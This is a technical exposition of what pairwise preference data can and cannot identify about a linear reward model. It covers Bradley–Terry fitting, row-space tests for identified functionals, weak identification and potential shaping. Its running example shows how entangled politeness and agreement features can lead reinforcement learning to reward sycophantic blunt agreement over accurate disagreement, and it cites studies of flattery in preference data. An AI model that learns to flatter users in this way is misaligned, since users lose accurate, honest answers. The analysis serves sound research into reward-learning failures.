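# What preference data can identify about a reward, and what minimum-norm solutions fill in

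## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why many rewards fit

Reward learning from human comparisons turns people's choices into a numerical score, called a reward, that a machine-learning system can optimise. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A statistical model fitted to many such choices can then assign a reward to any response, including those nobody compared. Developers use this technique to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to define. However, the choices usually do not fully determine the reward. Many rewards can fit them equally well, even with unlimited choices, and two of these rewards can rank a new pair of responses in opposite orders.

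### From choices to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they draw new responses from the language model, score each one with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score replaces a human reader's judgment in this last step, training also pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Developers now also train on tasks with checkable answers, which don't require human comparisons. Lambert sees comparisons as useful mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Mistakes in the reward are also hard to notice in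 these areas.

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The formula depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the Bradley–Terry model is only a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The argument below assumes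 that every rater behaves exactly as the formula predicts, because the ambiguity at issue remains even then.

To compute a reward, the model needs a description of the response. The feature vector φ is a list of numbers that describes a response to a prompt, and the reward parameters θ are the weights that turn this list into a reward:

r = θ·φ

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. For two compared responses, δ is the feature difference, φ_A − φ_B. The difference between their rewards is then θ·φ_A − θ·φ_B = δ·θ, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(δ·θ).

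Suppose unlimited raters judge one pair. Their choices give the probability P exactly, and inverting the logistic function gives δ·θ = log(P/(1 − P)). This one number is all we can learn about θ from the pair, and it isn't enough to determine θ if θ has three entries. Stacking the feature differences of all compared pairs as rows gives the comparison matrix D, and we can learn only the list of numbers Dθ from unlimited labels on each of those pairs.

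In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built a comparison matrix of this kind from real data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 named features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The matrix has a row for each pair and a column for each feature, and each entry is −1, 0 or +1. A logistic regression on these entries correctly predicted 71.3% of the human choices that were not used to fit it. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%.

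The near-tie is good evidence that a short list of features can predict choices well, but weaker evidence that the two models learned the same reward. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, and two rewards that give the same reward difference for every pair from that source will score identically on the test, even if they disagree on other pairs.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same regression to votes from a French chatbot arena, where users vote between responses from two language models. The features describe presentation, including formatting and length, and each weight measures how strongly a difference in that feature is associated with the vote.

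### Why a linear model, when reward models are neural networks

A reward model used in practice is a large neural network with no hand-written list of features such as "accuracy" or "politeness", but its last step still has the form r = θ·φ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the next-word prediction layer of a trained language model with a linear projection from the final hidden state to a single number. The final hidden state is the network's last internal description of the text, typically a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector is φ, and the weights of the new layer are θ. Networks built this way range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

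Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, base their theory on this last layer and hold φ fixed, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the three steps above, training could adjust φ along with θ. The linear analysis therefore describes the last layer exactly but the whole network only in part, because it leaves out how the features change during training.

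Freezing φ can only understate the ambiguity. Any reward that the last layer can express with φ frozen can also be expressed when the earlier layers are trained. So if several settings of the last layer fit the comparisons equally well, the full network has at least that many ways to fit them.

### An example with three attributes

Describe each response by three attributes, each either present (1) or absent (0): accuracy, politeness, and agreement with the user. An accurate, blunt response that disagrees has the feature vector (1, 0, 0). Suppose the raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with true parameters

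θ = (2, 1.2, −0.2).

They care most about accuracy, they like politeness, and they hold mere agreement slightly against a response.

The dataset contains two kinds of pair. In the first kind, the responses have the same tone and take the same side, but only one is accurate, so δ = (1, 0, 0). In the second kind, the responses are equally accurate, but one is polite and agrees while the other is blunt and disagrees, so δ = (0, 1, 1). No pair varies politeness alone or agreement alone, because the polite responses are always the ones that agree. Without repeats, D has two rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

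With unlimited labels the first kind of pair reveals the value 2: raters pick the accurate response about 88% of the time. The second kind reveals 1.2 + (−0.2) = 1, from a choice rate of about 73%. Any θ with a first entry of 2 and with second and third entries that add up to 1 predicts exactly these rates. The rewards that fit are therefore all those of the form

θ = (2, t, 1 − t)

for any number t. The truth is t = 1.2, and nothing in the data favours it over t = 0 or t = 50.

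This matters once the language model produces responses that break the old pattern. For example, a user might share a business plan and plainly hope for approval. The model could disagree politely, (0, 1, 0), or agree bluntly, (0, 0, 1). The rewards for these replies differ by t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1, so which one is higher depends on t, the one number that the comparisons leave open.

| A reward that fits | Accurate minus inaccurate | Polite and agreeing minus blunt and disagreeing | Polite disagreement minus blunt agreement |
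|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2, −0.2), the truth | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Under the true parameters, about 80% of raters would choose the polite disagreement. A reward model that happened to learn (2, 0, 1) would predict about 27%, and reinforcement learning against that model would favour blunt agreement.

The example exaggerates a pattern that researchers have found in real data. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattering behaviour in language models, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The responses that raters preferred contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, so a supportive message and a soft manner were both associated with being preferred. Sharma and colleagues used two features for matching the user's beliefs, one for stated beliefs and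 one for implied beliefs. The estimated weights of these two features had the strongest correlation of any pair, −0.3, and the researchers reported their combined effect. One would expect a negative correlation if the two features often appear together, because the data then determine the sum of the weights more precisely than either weight alone. A correlation of −0.3 indicates only mild entanglement, compared with total entanglement in the running example.

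People also don't always prefer the response that agrees with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined this using three datasets and a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Real datasets therefore probably contain some pairs in which the more polite response is not the one that agrees more. How close a reward model is to the situation in the table depends on how many of these pairs its training data contains and which kinds of prompt they cover.

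### Noise and non-identification

A dataset can leave the true θ uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise, which arises because raters are inconsistent and a finite number of choices gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. More labels reduce it. With 100 labels on pairs of the second kind, the estimate of the sum, whose true value is 1, is typically off by about 0.23, and with 10,000 labels by about 0.023. The second reason is that these labels give information only about the sum, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the error in t.

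Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps, one from the observations to their probability distribution and one from that distribution to the parameters of interest. He called the difficulty in the second step the identification problem. To study it, we suppose that the distribution is known and ask what remains uncertain. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease it. In the example, a new assumption might be that agreement has no value in itself, which forces t = 1. A new kind of data would be a pair that differs only in politeness, which would reveal the missing 1.2 directly.

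A quantity is identified if it has the same value under every reward that fits unlimited data of the given kind. In the example, the weight on accuracy is identified but the weight on politeness is not. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of equally plausible rewards the feasible set, which in the example is the family (2, t, 1 − t).

The distinction also explains how a proof that reward learning converges can be correct even though t remains free. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. However, they measure this error on the compared pairs, as the root mean square of the errors in reward difference that the error in θ causes. An estimate of (2, 0, 1) misses the true θ by (0, −1.2, 1.2). This causes an error of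 0 on pairs of the first kind and −1.2 + 1.2 = 0 on pairs of the second kind, so the measured error is 0. When several θ fit the data equally well, their definition of the estimator accepts any of them.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result for the ideal case in which the rater observes everything and the choice probabilities are known for all pairs of possible behaviours. Those probabilities determine the total reward of each behaviour up to a single added constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best. Actual datasets contain only a small selection of pairs, and comparisons identify reward differences only over the range that the data cover, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about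 format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

### The same facts as a picture

Since the accuracy weight is settled at 2, each candidate reward can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its politeness weight on the horizontal axis and its agreement weight on the vertical axis. The requirement that these two weights add up to 1 gives a straight line that slopes down through (0, 1), (1, 0) and the true point (1.2, −0.2). With few labels, the line is blurred into a band. More labels narrow the band towards the line but never shorten it.

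A step perpendicular to the line, in the direction (1, 1), changes the sum and so changes how often raters should pick the polite, agreeing response. The data therefore constrain θ in that direction. The set of all such directions is the row space, which consists of all linear combinations of the rows of D. When accuracy is included, these are the vectors of the form (a, b, b). A step along the line, in the direction (1, −1), moves weight from agreement to politeness and does not change any reward difference in the data. This is a null direction, written (0, 1, −1) when accuracy is included, and its dot product with each row of D is zero.

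A linear functional is a weighted sum c·θ of the reward parameters, and every reward difference between two responses is one. It gives each point on the graph paper a value. The functional with c = (0, 1, 1) has the value 1 all along the line of fitting rewards. The functional that compares polite disagreement with blunt agreement has c = (0, 1, −1), and its value increases steadily along the same line, from −1 at (0, 1) to 0 halfway to (1, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 1.4 at the truth. A short algebraic test on c and D shows, without a drawing, whether a functional is constant along the line or varies.

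A norm measures the size of θ as its distance from the origin. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, so (2, 1, 0) has an L1 norm of 3 and an L2 norm of about 2.24. A weighted norm gives some parameters more weight than others. The choice of norm doesn't affect which rewards fit the comparisons, only how those rewards rank by size. The minimum-norm solution is the reward with the smallest norm among those that fit.

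Many decisions don't depend on the open direction. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise how much ambiguity several common kinds of feedback leave, and observe that this ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. For example, a system choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate response with the same tone and stance can use any member of the family (2, t, 1 − t), because every member scores the accurate response 2 higher. But the reply to the user with the business plan depends on which member the system uses.

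## Which weighted sums of the reward parameters the data determine

The comparisons in the running example settle the value of accuracy but leave open the choice between polite disagreement and blunt agreement. One algebraic condition separates the two cases. A linear functional c·θ is identified exactly when c lies in the row space of D, which means that there are weights w₁, …, w_m, one for each compared pair, such that

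c = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_mδ_m.

The weights may be negative. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every pair in D has unlimited labels, and that θ can be any vector.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose that such weights exist. Taking the dot product of both sides with θ gives

c·θ = w₁(δ₁·θ) + w₂(δ₂·θ) + … + w_m(δ_m·θ).

The choice rate on each pair determines its δ·θ, so the right-hand side is known, and every θ that fits the data gives the same total. A reward model can therefore reliably predict choices on some pairs that nobody compared. An accurate, polite, agreeing response differs from an inaccurate, blunt, disagreeing one by (1, 1, 1), which is the sum of the two rows in the example. The reward difference must be 2 + 1 = 3, so about 95% of raters would pick the first response.

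Now suppose that no such weights exist. Any vector splits into a part inside the row space and a remainder perpendicular to it, so write c = c_R + c_N. The remainder c_N isn't zero, because otherwise c would lie in the row space. It is perpendicular to every row of D, so it is a null direction, and if θ fits the data then θ + s·c_N fits equally well for any number s. The value of the functional at this new point is

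c·(θ + s·c_N) = c·θ + s|c_N|²,

where |c_N|² is the squared length of c_N. As s runs through all numbers, so does the value. The data therefore leave even the sign of c·θ open.

With unlimited labels, the data either determine a weighted sum exactly or don't constrain it at all. A limit on the size of θ would confine the undetermined sums to a range. If we knew that the L2 norm of θ was at most 3, t would have to lie between −1 and 2, and the reward difference between polite disagreement and blunt agreement would lie between −3 and 3. That still allows anything from 5% to 95% of raters to prefer the polite disagreement.

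### Estimable functions in regression

The same problem arises in linear regression, which cannot determine all its coefficients when some columns of the data table are weighted sums of other columns. In the 1940s the statistician R. C. Bose studied which weighted sums of the coefficients such data can still estimate, and these became known as estimable functions. Zimmerman (2020), in the textbook *Linear Model Theory*, calls a function of the coefficients estimable if the data allow an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is correct on average. The software company SAS derives the row-space condition from this definition in its documentation. The expected value of any weighted sum of the observations is the same weighted sum of the table's rows, multiplied by the coefficients. An unbiased estimate of c·θ therefore requires weights for which the weighted sum of the rows equals c.

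The definition by unbiasedness doesn't work for human choices. The expected value of any estimate computed from a fixed number of yes-or-no choices is a polynomial in the choice probabilities. The reward difference, log(P/(1 − P)), is not a polynomial, so no estimate of it is exactly unbiased, even with thousands of labels for the pair. The definition by identification still works, because it depends only on which values are compatible with the true probabilities. Seely (1977), in *Estimability and Linear Hypotheses*, mentioned an identifiability condition as another way to justify restricting attention to estimable functions.

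Econometricians have extended the idea to problems with infinitely many unknowns. In *Is Completeness Necessary?*, Babii and Florens (2017) study equations of the form Kf = r, where f is an unknown function and K is an operator that plays the role of D. The usual condition for a unique solution is completeness, which no test can check in full generality. They argue that identifying all of f matters less than identifying finite-dimensional quantities that depend on it, and they develop confidence intervals for linear functionals of the part of f that the data determine. In their setting, too, the set of solutions is unbounded unless a further constraint is added.

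### Testing a functional

The proof translates directly into a calculation:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition D = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the singular value attached to each one measures how much a step in that direction changes the reward differences in the data.
2. Keep the directions v₁, …, v_r whose singular values are not zero. They span the row space.
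3. Project c onto them: c_R = (v₁·c)v₁ + … + (v_r·c)v_r.
4. Subtract to get the residual c − c_R. If it is zero, c·θ is identified, and any θ that fits gives its value. Otherwise c·θ is not identified.

In the running example, the singular values are √2 for the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, 1 for (1, 0, 0), and 0 for the null direction (0, 1, −1)/√2. The table shows the results of the test for five weighted sums, along with their values across the family θ = (2, t, 1 − t).

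| Quantity | c | Residual | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, polite and agreeing minus inaccurate, blunt and disagreeing | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Politeness plus agreement | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Politeness alone | (0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, −½) | t |
| Accurate disagreement minus inaccurate agreement, both blunt | (1, 0, −1) | (0, ½, −½) | 1 + t |
| Politeness minus agreement | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 2t − 1 |

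The fourth quantity is perhaps the most worrying. The data determine the weight on accuracy exactly, but not whether an accurate, unwelcome reply scores higher than an inaccurate, welcome one, because the two replies also differ in agreement. The true gap between their scores is 2.2, but any t below −1 makes the gap negative.

The test uses only c and D, so a developer can run it before paying for any labels. Repeated rows don't change the result, and neither do the raters' preferences. SAS makes the corresponding point about regression, where estimability depends on the row space and not on the coefficients' values. It adds that all solutions of a rank-deficient regression give the same value for an estimable function, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

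Real features complicate the second step. Computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which to treat them as zero. Errors in the features are a more serious problem. If a grader misread the tone of a few responses in the running example, D would acquire rows such as (0, 0, 1), and every functional would pass the test for identification because of grading mistakes. Babii and Florens analyse a related problem, since they must estimate K from data. They find that errors in K can affect accuracy even when the equation has no unique solution, because the estimated operator may not map the null part of f to zero. A developer who takes features from a network's last layer doesn't have this problem, as the network computes φ exactly, but may well have many tiny, nonzero singular values.

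### How precisely finite data determine a functional

With a finite number of labels, an identified functional also has a standard error, the typical size of the error in its estimate. The calculation starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as θ moves away from its best value. One label on a pair with feature difference δ and choice probability p contributes p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where δδᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of δ. Adding up the labels gives

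I = Σ p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

For an identified c, the approximate variance of the estimate of c·θ is

cᵀI⁺c.

The matrix I⁺ is the pseudoinverse of I, which inverts the positive eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Zhu and colleagues prove that when I is invertible, the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with covariance I⁻¹. Using I⁺ in place of I⁻¹ extends this result to weighted sums whose weight vectors lie in the row space, because the likelihood depends only on the component of θ in that space, and I is invertible when restricted to it.

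This formula gives the standard error of about 0.23 quoted earlier for 100 labels on the pair that differs by (0, 1, 1). For that pair, p(1 − p) is about 0.197, so the information about the sum of the two weights is 19.7 and the standard error is 1/√19.7. The same number of labels on the accuracy pair gives a larger standard error, about 0.31, because raters agree more often on that pair and nearly unanimous labels provide less information about the size of the gap. For the uncompared pair that differs by (1, 1, 1), adding the two variances gives a standard error of about 0.38.

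The variance formula can be badly misleading unless one runs the row-space test first. For the unidentified contrast (0, 1, −1), it returns exactly zero because I⁺ maps null directions to zero. A program that reported this as a standard error would imply that the contrast is known exactly, even though the data contain no information about it.

The formula also assumes independent labels. Developers sometimes ask a rater to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, which are not independent. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate from split pairs is still consistent but has a larger variance in large samples than the estimate from the whole ranking, and they derive the corrected covariance. Splitting does not change the row space.

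### Weak identification

Adding one label on a pair that differs by (0, 1, −1), a polite disagreement and a blunt agreement of equal accuracy, gives D a third independent row. The row space of D then contains every vector, so all three weights pass the test. But the true reward difference on this pair is 1.4, so p is about 0.80, and the label contributes information of only about 0.16. The standard error of the contrast is about 2.5. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −3.5 to 6.3, which includes nearly every value of practical interest.

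Even the standard error of 2.5 understates the uncertainty, because the formula is a large-sample approximation. With one label on the pair, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the contrast is infinite, because the likelihood keeps rising as the probability of the observed choice approaches 1. It takes about 13 labels for the true difference to be twice its standard error, and about 124 to estimate the contrast as precisely as we can estimate the sum with 100.

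In practice, identification is therefore a matter of degree. The yes-or-no test is still useful for finding the weighted sums that no number of further labels of the same kind could determine. For the sums that pass, the standard error measures how precisely the data determine them, and it can differ greatly between sums estimated from the same dataset. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs of equal accuracy, 9,900 differ by (0, 1, 1) and 100 by (0, 1, −1). The standard error is about 0.02 for the sum of the last two weights and about 0.25 for their difference.

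Correlations between estimated weights are a quick way to check which weighted sums the data determine. After the single extra label, the estimates of the politeness and agreement weights have a correlation of about −0.98. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.3 between their two belief-matching features. If both weights are about equally uncertain, that makes the standard error of their difference only about 1.4 times that of their sum. In a last layer with thousands of features, pairwise correlations wouldn't reveal a null direction that involves many features at once.

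### What the convergence bound covers

The convergence guarantee of Zhu and colleagues doesn't cover errors along null directions, as the estimate (2, 0, 1) illustrated. Its exact form shows what it does cover. The error is a semi-norm defined by the data covariance Σ_D, the average of δδᵀ over the n comparisons:

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ = √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ_D(θ̂ − θ)).

With probability at least 1 − η, this error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/η))/n), where d is the number of parameters. Unlike a norm, a semi-norm can be zero for nonzero vectors, and this one is zero for every null direction of D.

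The bound does control every identified functional. For c in the row space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|c·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(cᵀΣ_D⁺c) · ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ.

The first factor is large when few comparisons vary in the direction of c, which is again weak identification. The constant in the bound also contains a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a reward difference of L·B. Here L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B is the greatest allowed norm of θ. When L·B = 5, 1/γ is about 150. This factor covers the worst case, in which choices are nearly unanimous, and actual errors may be much smaller.

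Zhu and colleagues obtain identifiability by assuming that the entries of θ sum to zero and that its L2 norm is at most B. *Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models*, a set of notes on regression, lists three ways to handle a rank-deficient model: impose side conditions like these, rewrite the model with fewer parameters, or limit inference to estimable functions. In the running example, rewriting would mean keeping an accuracy weight of 2 and a single weight of 1 for "polite and agreeing". A side condition might set the agreement weight to zero, which gives t = 1, or make the politeness and agreement weights equal, which gives t = ½. These two choices give the same value for every identified functional, but the first scores polite disagreement 1 higher than blunt agreement, while the second scores them equally.

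The sum-to-zero condition is harmless in the case it was designed for, where each response has its own parameter and no features are shared. Every comparison then depends only on the difference between two parameters, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and (1, 1, …, 1) is a null direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is the only null direction if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. In that case, setting the sum to zero fixes the constant, which is all that the data leave undetermined.

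With shared features, requiring the entries of the reward to sum to zero may not work. In the running example, (1, 1, 1) lies in the row space, so the entries of every reward that fits have the same sum, which is 3. A sum of zero would contradict the data. The requirement also wouldn't determine t, because moving weight from agreement to politeness leaves the sum unchanged.

Assuming a bound B on the norm of θ does not identify θ in the null directions. Zhu and colleagues give a version of their result that also counts the ordinary length of the error, multiplied by a small constant, so it covers the null directions too. But its guarantee there never falls below a constant times B, however many labels are collected. They use this version to choose responses cautiously when data are limited, which is a separate problem from estimating θ.

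### When raters never waver

The argument so far assumes that raters are inconsistent in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, so we can infer how much worse a response is from how often they choose it. If they instead always choose the response with the higher reward, a label gives only the sign of δ·θ. This places θ in a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane through the origin. Labels on other pairs narrow this region to a cone, and labeling the same pair again adds no information.

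When raters are perfectly consistent, their choices don't determine the scale of θ. If θ explains every choice, so does any positive multiple of it, so no weighted sum c·θ has an identified value other than zero. The choices still determine the signs of some weighted sums. If each δ is oriented so that the preferred response comes first, c·θ is certain to be positive exactly when c is a sum of the δ vectors with non-negative weights that are not all zero. The row-space condition has the same form but allows weights of either sign, so perfectly consistent raters give strictly less information than inconsistent ones.

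In the running example, an accurate, blunt disagreement differs from an inaccurate, polite agreement by (1, −1, −1), the first row of D minus the second. Data from Bradley–Terry raters determine the reward difference as 2 − 1 = 1, and about 73% of these raters would choose the accurate reply. If raters instead always chose the reply with the higher reward, we would learn that accuracy is good and that politeness with agreement is good, but not which matters more. New pairs that trade one against the other would narrow the cone, and enough variety among them could determine the direction of θ, though never its length.

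Even when raters are inconsistent, the scale of the reward is partly a convention. Zhu and colleagues note that one can divide all rewards by a temperature, a number that represents how erratic the choices are, and they set it to 1. Doubling both θ and the temperature leaves every choice rate unchanged, so the value of 1 for politeness plus agreement is measured in units of the raters' inconsistency.

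### When the reward is not linear in its parameters

If training adjusts the whole network, a pair's reward difference is no longer δ·θ, and D has no fixed rows. We can instead use the gradient g of the difference, which lists how fast the difference changes as each parameter changes. A small step v in the parameters changes the difference by about g·v. In the linear case, g is δ.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) use this construction in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* to analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is than the original to produce a response. The authors take the gradients of all admissible pairs at the true parameters and call their span the identifiable tangent space. They observe that if the candidate responses to a prompt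 are near-duplicates, some parameter directions cannot be identified, however many comparisons one collects. Their guarantees therefore assume that the candidates differ enough and that the sampled pairs cover the identifiable space.

The same test then applies with gradients in place of feature differences. The test is whether the gradient of the new pair's reward difference lies in the span of the gradients for the compared pairs. If it does at every nearby setting of the parameters, and the dimension of the span stays constant there, then all nearby settings that fit the data give the new pair the same reward difference.

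The local test rules out only nearby alternatives. Suppose the weight on accuracy were a², with a as the adjustable parameter. If the data give a² = 2, then a ≈ 1.41 passes the test because the gradient 2a is not zero there, but a ≈ −1.41 fits just as well. This ambiguity is harmless because both settings assign the same reward to every response. In a large network, however, two distant settings could agree on every compared pair and still disagree on others, and a gradient calculation at one would not reveal the other. Han and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the expected training loss has a unique minimum.

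## Where the undetermined directions come from

The null direction in the running example arose because polite responses always agreed with the user. Null directions have several other causes. A developer can recognise most of these causes by looking at the chosen pairs and features, before any rater sees a pair.

Changing the parameters by v changes a response's reward by v·φ, and raters' choices can't reveal the change if it shifts both compared rewards by the same amount. The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that raters compared. Rewards must shift equally along every line, so v is a null direction exactly when v·φ has the same value for all responses within each connected group. That value can differ between groups.

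### Constants for prompts and for groups of answers

Raters usually compare only answers to the same prompt. No line then joins the answers to one prompt with the answers to another, and we can add any number b(x) to the reward of every answer y to a prompt x:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x).

The number cancels in every comparison, and it can be different for every prompt.

The three attributes in the running example describe only the response, so the linear reward can't express such a constant. Suppose we add a fourth feature that equals 1 when the user shares their own work and 0 otherwise. Both answers to a prompt have the same value of this feature, so its column in D contains only zeros and (0, 0, 0, 1) is a null direction. A weight of −5 fits the data as well as a weight of 0, although it lowers the reward of every answer about the business plan by 5. A language model's final hidden state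 depends on both the prompt and the answer, so a reward model's last layer can probably express many such constants.

Comparisons can still reveal some effects of the prompt. If raters care more about politeness when users share their own work, we can include the product of the politeness feature and the feature that marks such prompts. This product differs between a polite and a blunt answer to the same prompt, so its weight affects which answer raters choose.

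The graph can also split within a single prompt. Raters might compare draft 1 with draft 2 and draft 3 with draft 4, but never compare a draft from one pair with a draft from the other. Adding the same constant to the rewards of drafts 1 and 2 then doesn't change how well the rewards fit the data. If each of n responses has its own reward parameter and the graph has k connected groups, the comparisons determine n − k dimensions and leave k constants free. Each new comparison between two separate groups removes one free constant.

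Shared features can also link groups, because the same v must produce the shifts in every group. With only the three original attributes, the data imply that the reward for an accurate, blunt answer to one prompt is exactly 1 higher than the reward for an inaccurate, polite, agreeing answer to another. Nobody compared answers across prompts, so this difference depends on the assumption that the three attributes account for the whole reward on every prompt. Adding the fourth feature removes that assumption, and the difference is no longer identified if only one of the two prompts contains the user's own work.

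### Attributes that vary together

Politeness and agreement have identical columns in D, and more generally every exact linear relation among the columns gives a null direction.

The relation has to hold only for differences within pairs. Suppose we add a pair of polite disagreements to the running example, one accurate and the other not. Politeness and agreement no longer match perfectly across responses. But the two new responses differ only in accuracy, so the pair adds another row (1, 0, 0) to D and leaves t undetermined. A developer who checks for entangled attributes should therefore look at the columns of D, not at the features of individual responses.

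Some relations between features hold by definition. If the features include the total number of words, the number inside lists and the number outside lists, the first is always the sum of the other two. Raising the weight on the total by 1 and lowering the other two weights by 1 therefore leaves the reward of every possible response unchanged. This ambiguity affects only the interpretation of the individual weights. Politeness and agreement, by contrast, go together only because of the habits of whoever wrote the responses, and reinforcement learning can produce responses that have one without the other.

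### More features than comparisons

A matrix with m rows has a row space of at most m dimensions, so m distinct comparisons over d features leave at least d − m null directions when d is larger than m. For example, a last layer with 4,096 features trained on 1,000 distinct pairs has at least 3,096 null directions, and only new pairs can reduce this number.

These directions usually have no simple description such as "politeness instead of agreement", and they affect almost every new comparison. In the running example, a new pair passes the row-space test whenever its two responses differ by the same amount in politeness and in agreement. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, a new feature difference would lie exactly in the row space only by coincidence. If its direction were random, on average about 24% of its squared length would lie in the row space. Real feature differences tend to resemble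 one another, so the share should be higher in practice, perhaps much higher.

Sharma and colleagues had enough pairs for their regression, which used 15,000 pairs to fit 23 named features. Pairs are too scarce when training adjusts every parameter of a network. According to the local test with gradients, a million comparisons leave at least 999 million directions undetermined in a billion-parameter network. This count probably exaggerates the practical ambiguity, since many of those directions may barely affect any response.

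### Reward scale and the noise in choices

If the raters' temperature T is unknown, the data also can't determine the scale of the reward, because the choice probability σ(δ·θ/T) depends only on θ/T. The row-space test on D doesn't detect this ambiguity, because changing the scale multiplies θ by a constant rather than adding a fixed vector to it. Setting T = 1 is harmless if every rater has the same temperature and the system only ranks responses.

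The reward's scale matters when the loss function adds other terms to the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that rescaling the reward can upset its balance with those terms. Changing the temperature changes how random the predicted choices are without affecting the other terms.

Assuming a common temperature also matters when different people label different kinds of pair. Suppose experts with a temperature of 1 label the accuracy pairs in the running example, and volunteers with an unknown temperature T label the pairs that differ in politeness and agreement. The experts' choices give an accuracy weight of 2. The volunteers choose the polite, agreeing response 73% of the time, from which we can infer only that the other two weights add up to T. The reward of an accurate, blunt disagreement minus that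 of an inaccurate, polite agreement is then 2 − T. This is 1 if the volunteers are as consistent as the experts (T = 1), but −1 if T = 3. If both groups labeled some of the same pairs, we could find T by dividing the experts' log-odds on those pairs by the volunteers'.

### Potential shaping

When a system acts over many steps, reward can also be shifted from one step to another. Reinforcement learning describes such a system by its state, the actions available in that state, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities of reaching each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives later rewards less weight.

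Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the return of an infinite trajectory changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. All trajectories that start in the same state shift equally, so their ranking is unchanged.

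In one example, an assistant's user is either stuck on a problem or has solved it. While the user is stuck, the assistant can attempt a solution, which always works, or wait, which leaves the user stuck. Once the problem is solved, the assistant can leave the solution alone or undo it. The original reward is 1 for each step that begins and ends with the problem solved, and 0 otherwise. In this example, γ = 0.5, and the chosen potential is 0 for "stuck" and 4 for "solved".

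| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck to stuck | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck to solved | 0 | 2 |
| Solved to solved | 1 | −1 |
| Solved to stuck | 0 | −4 |

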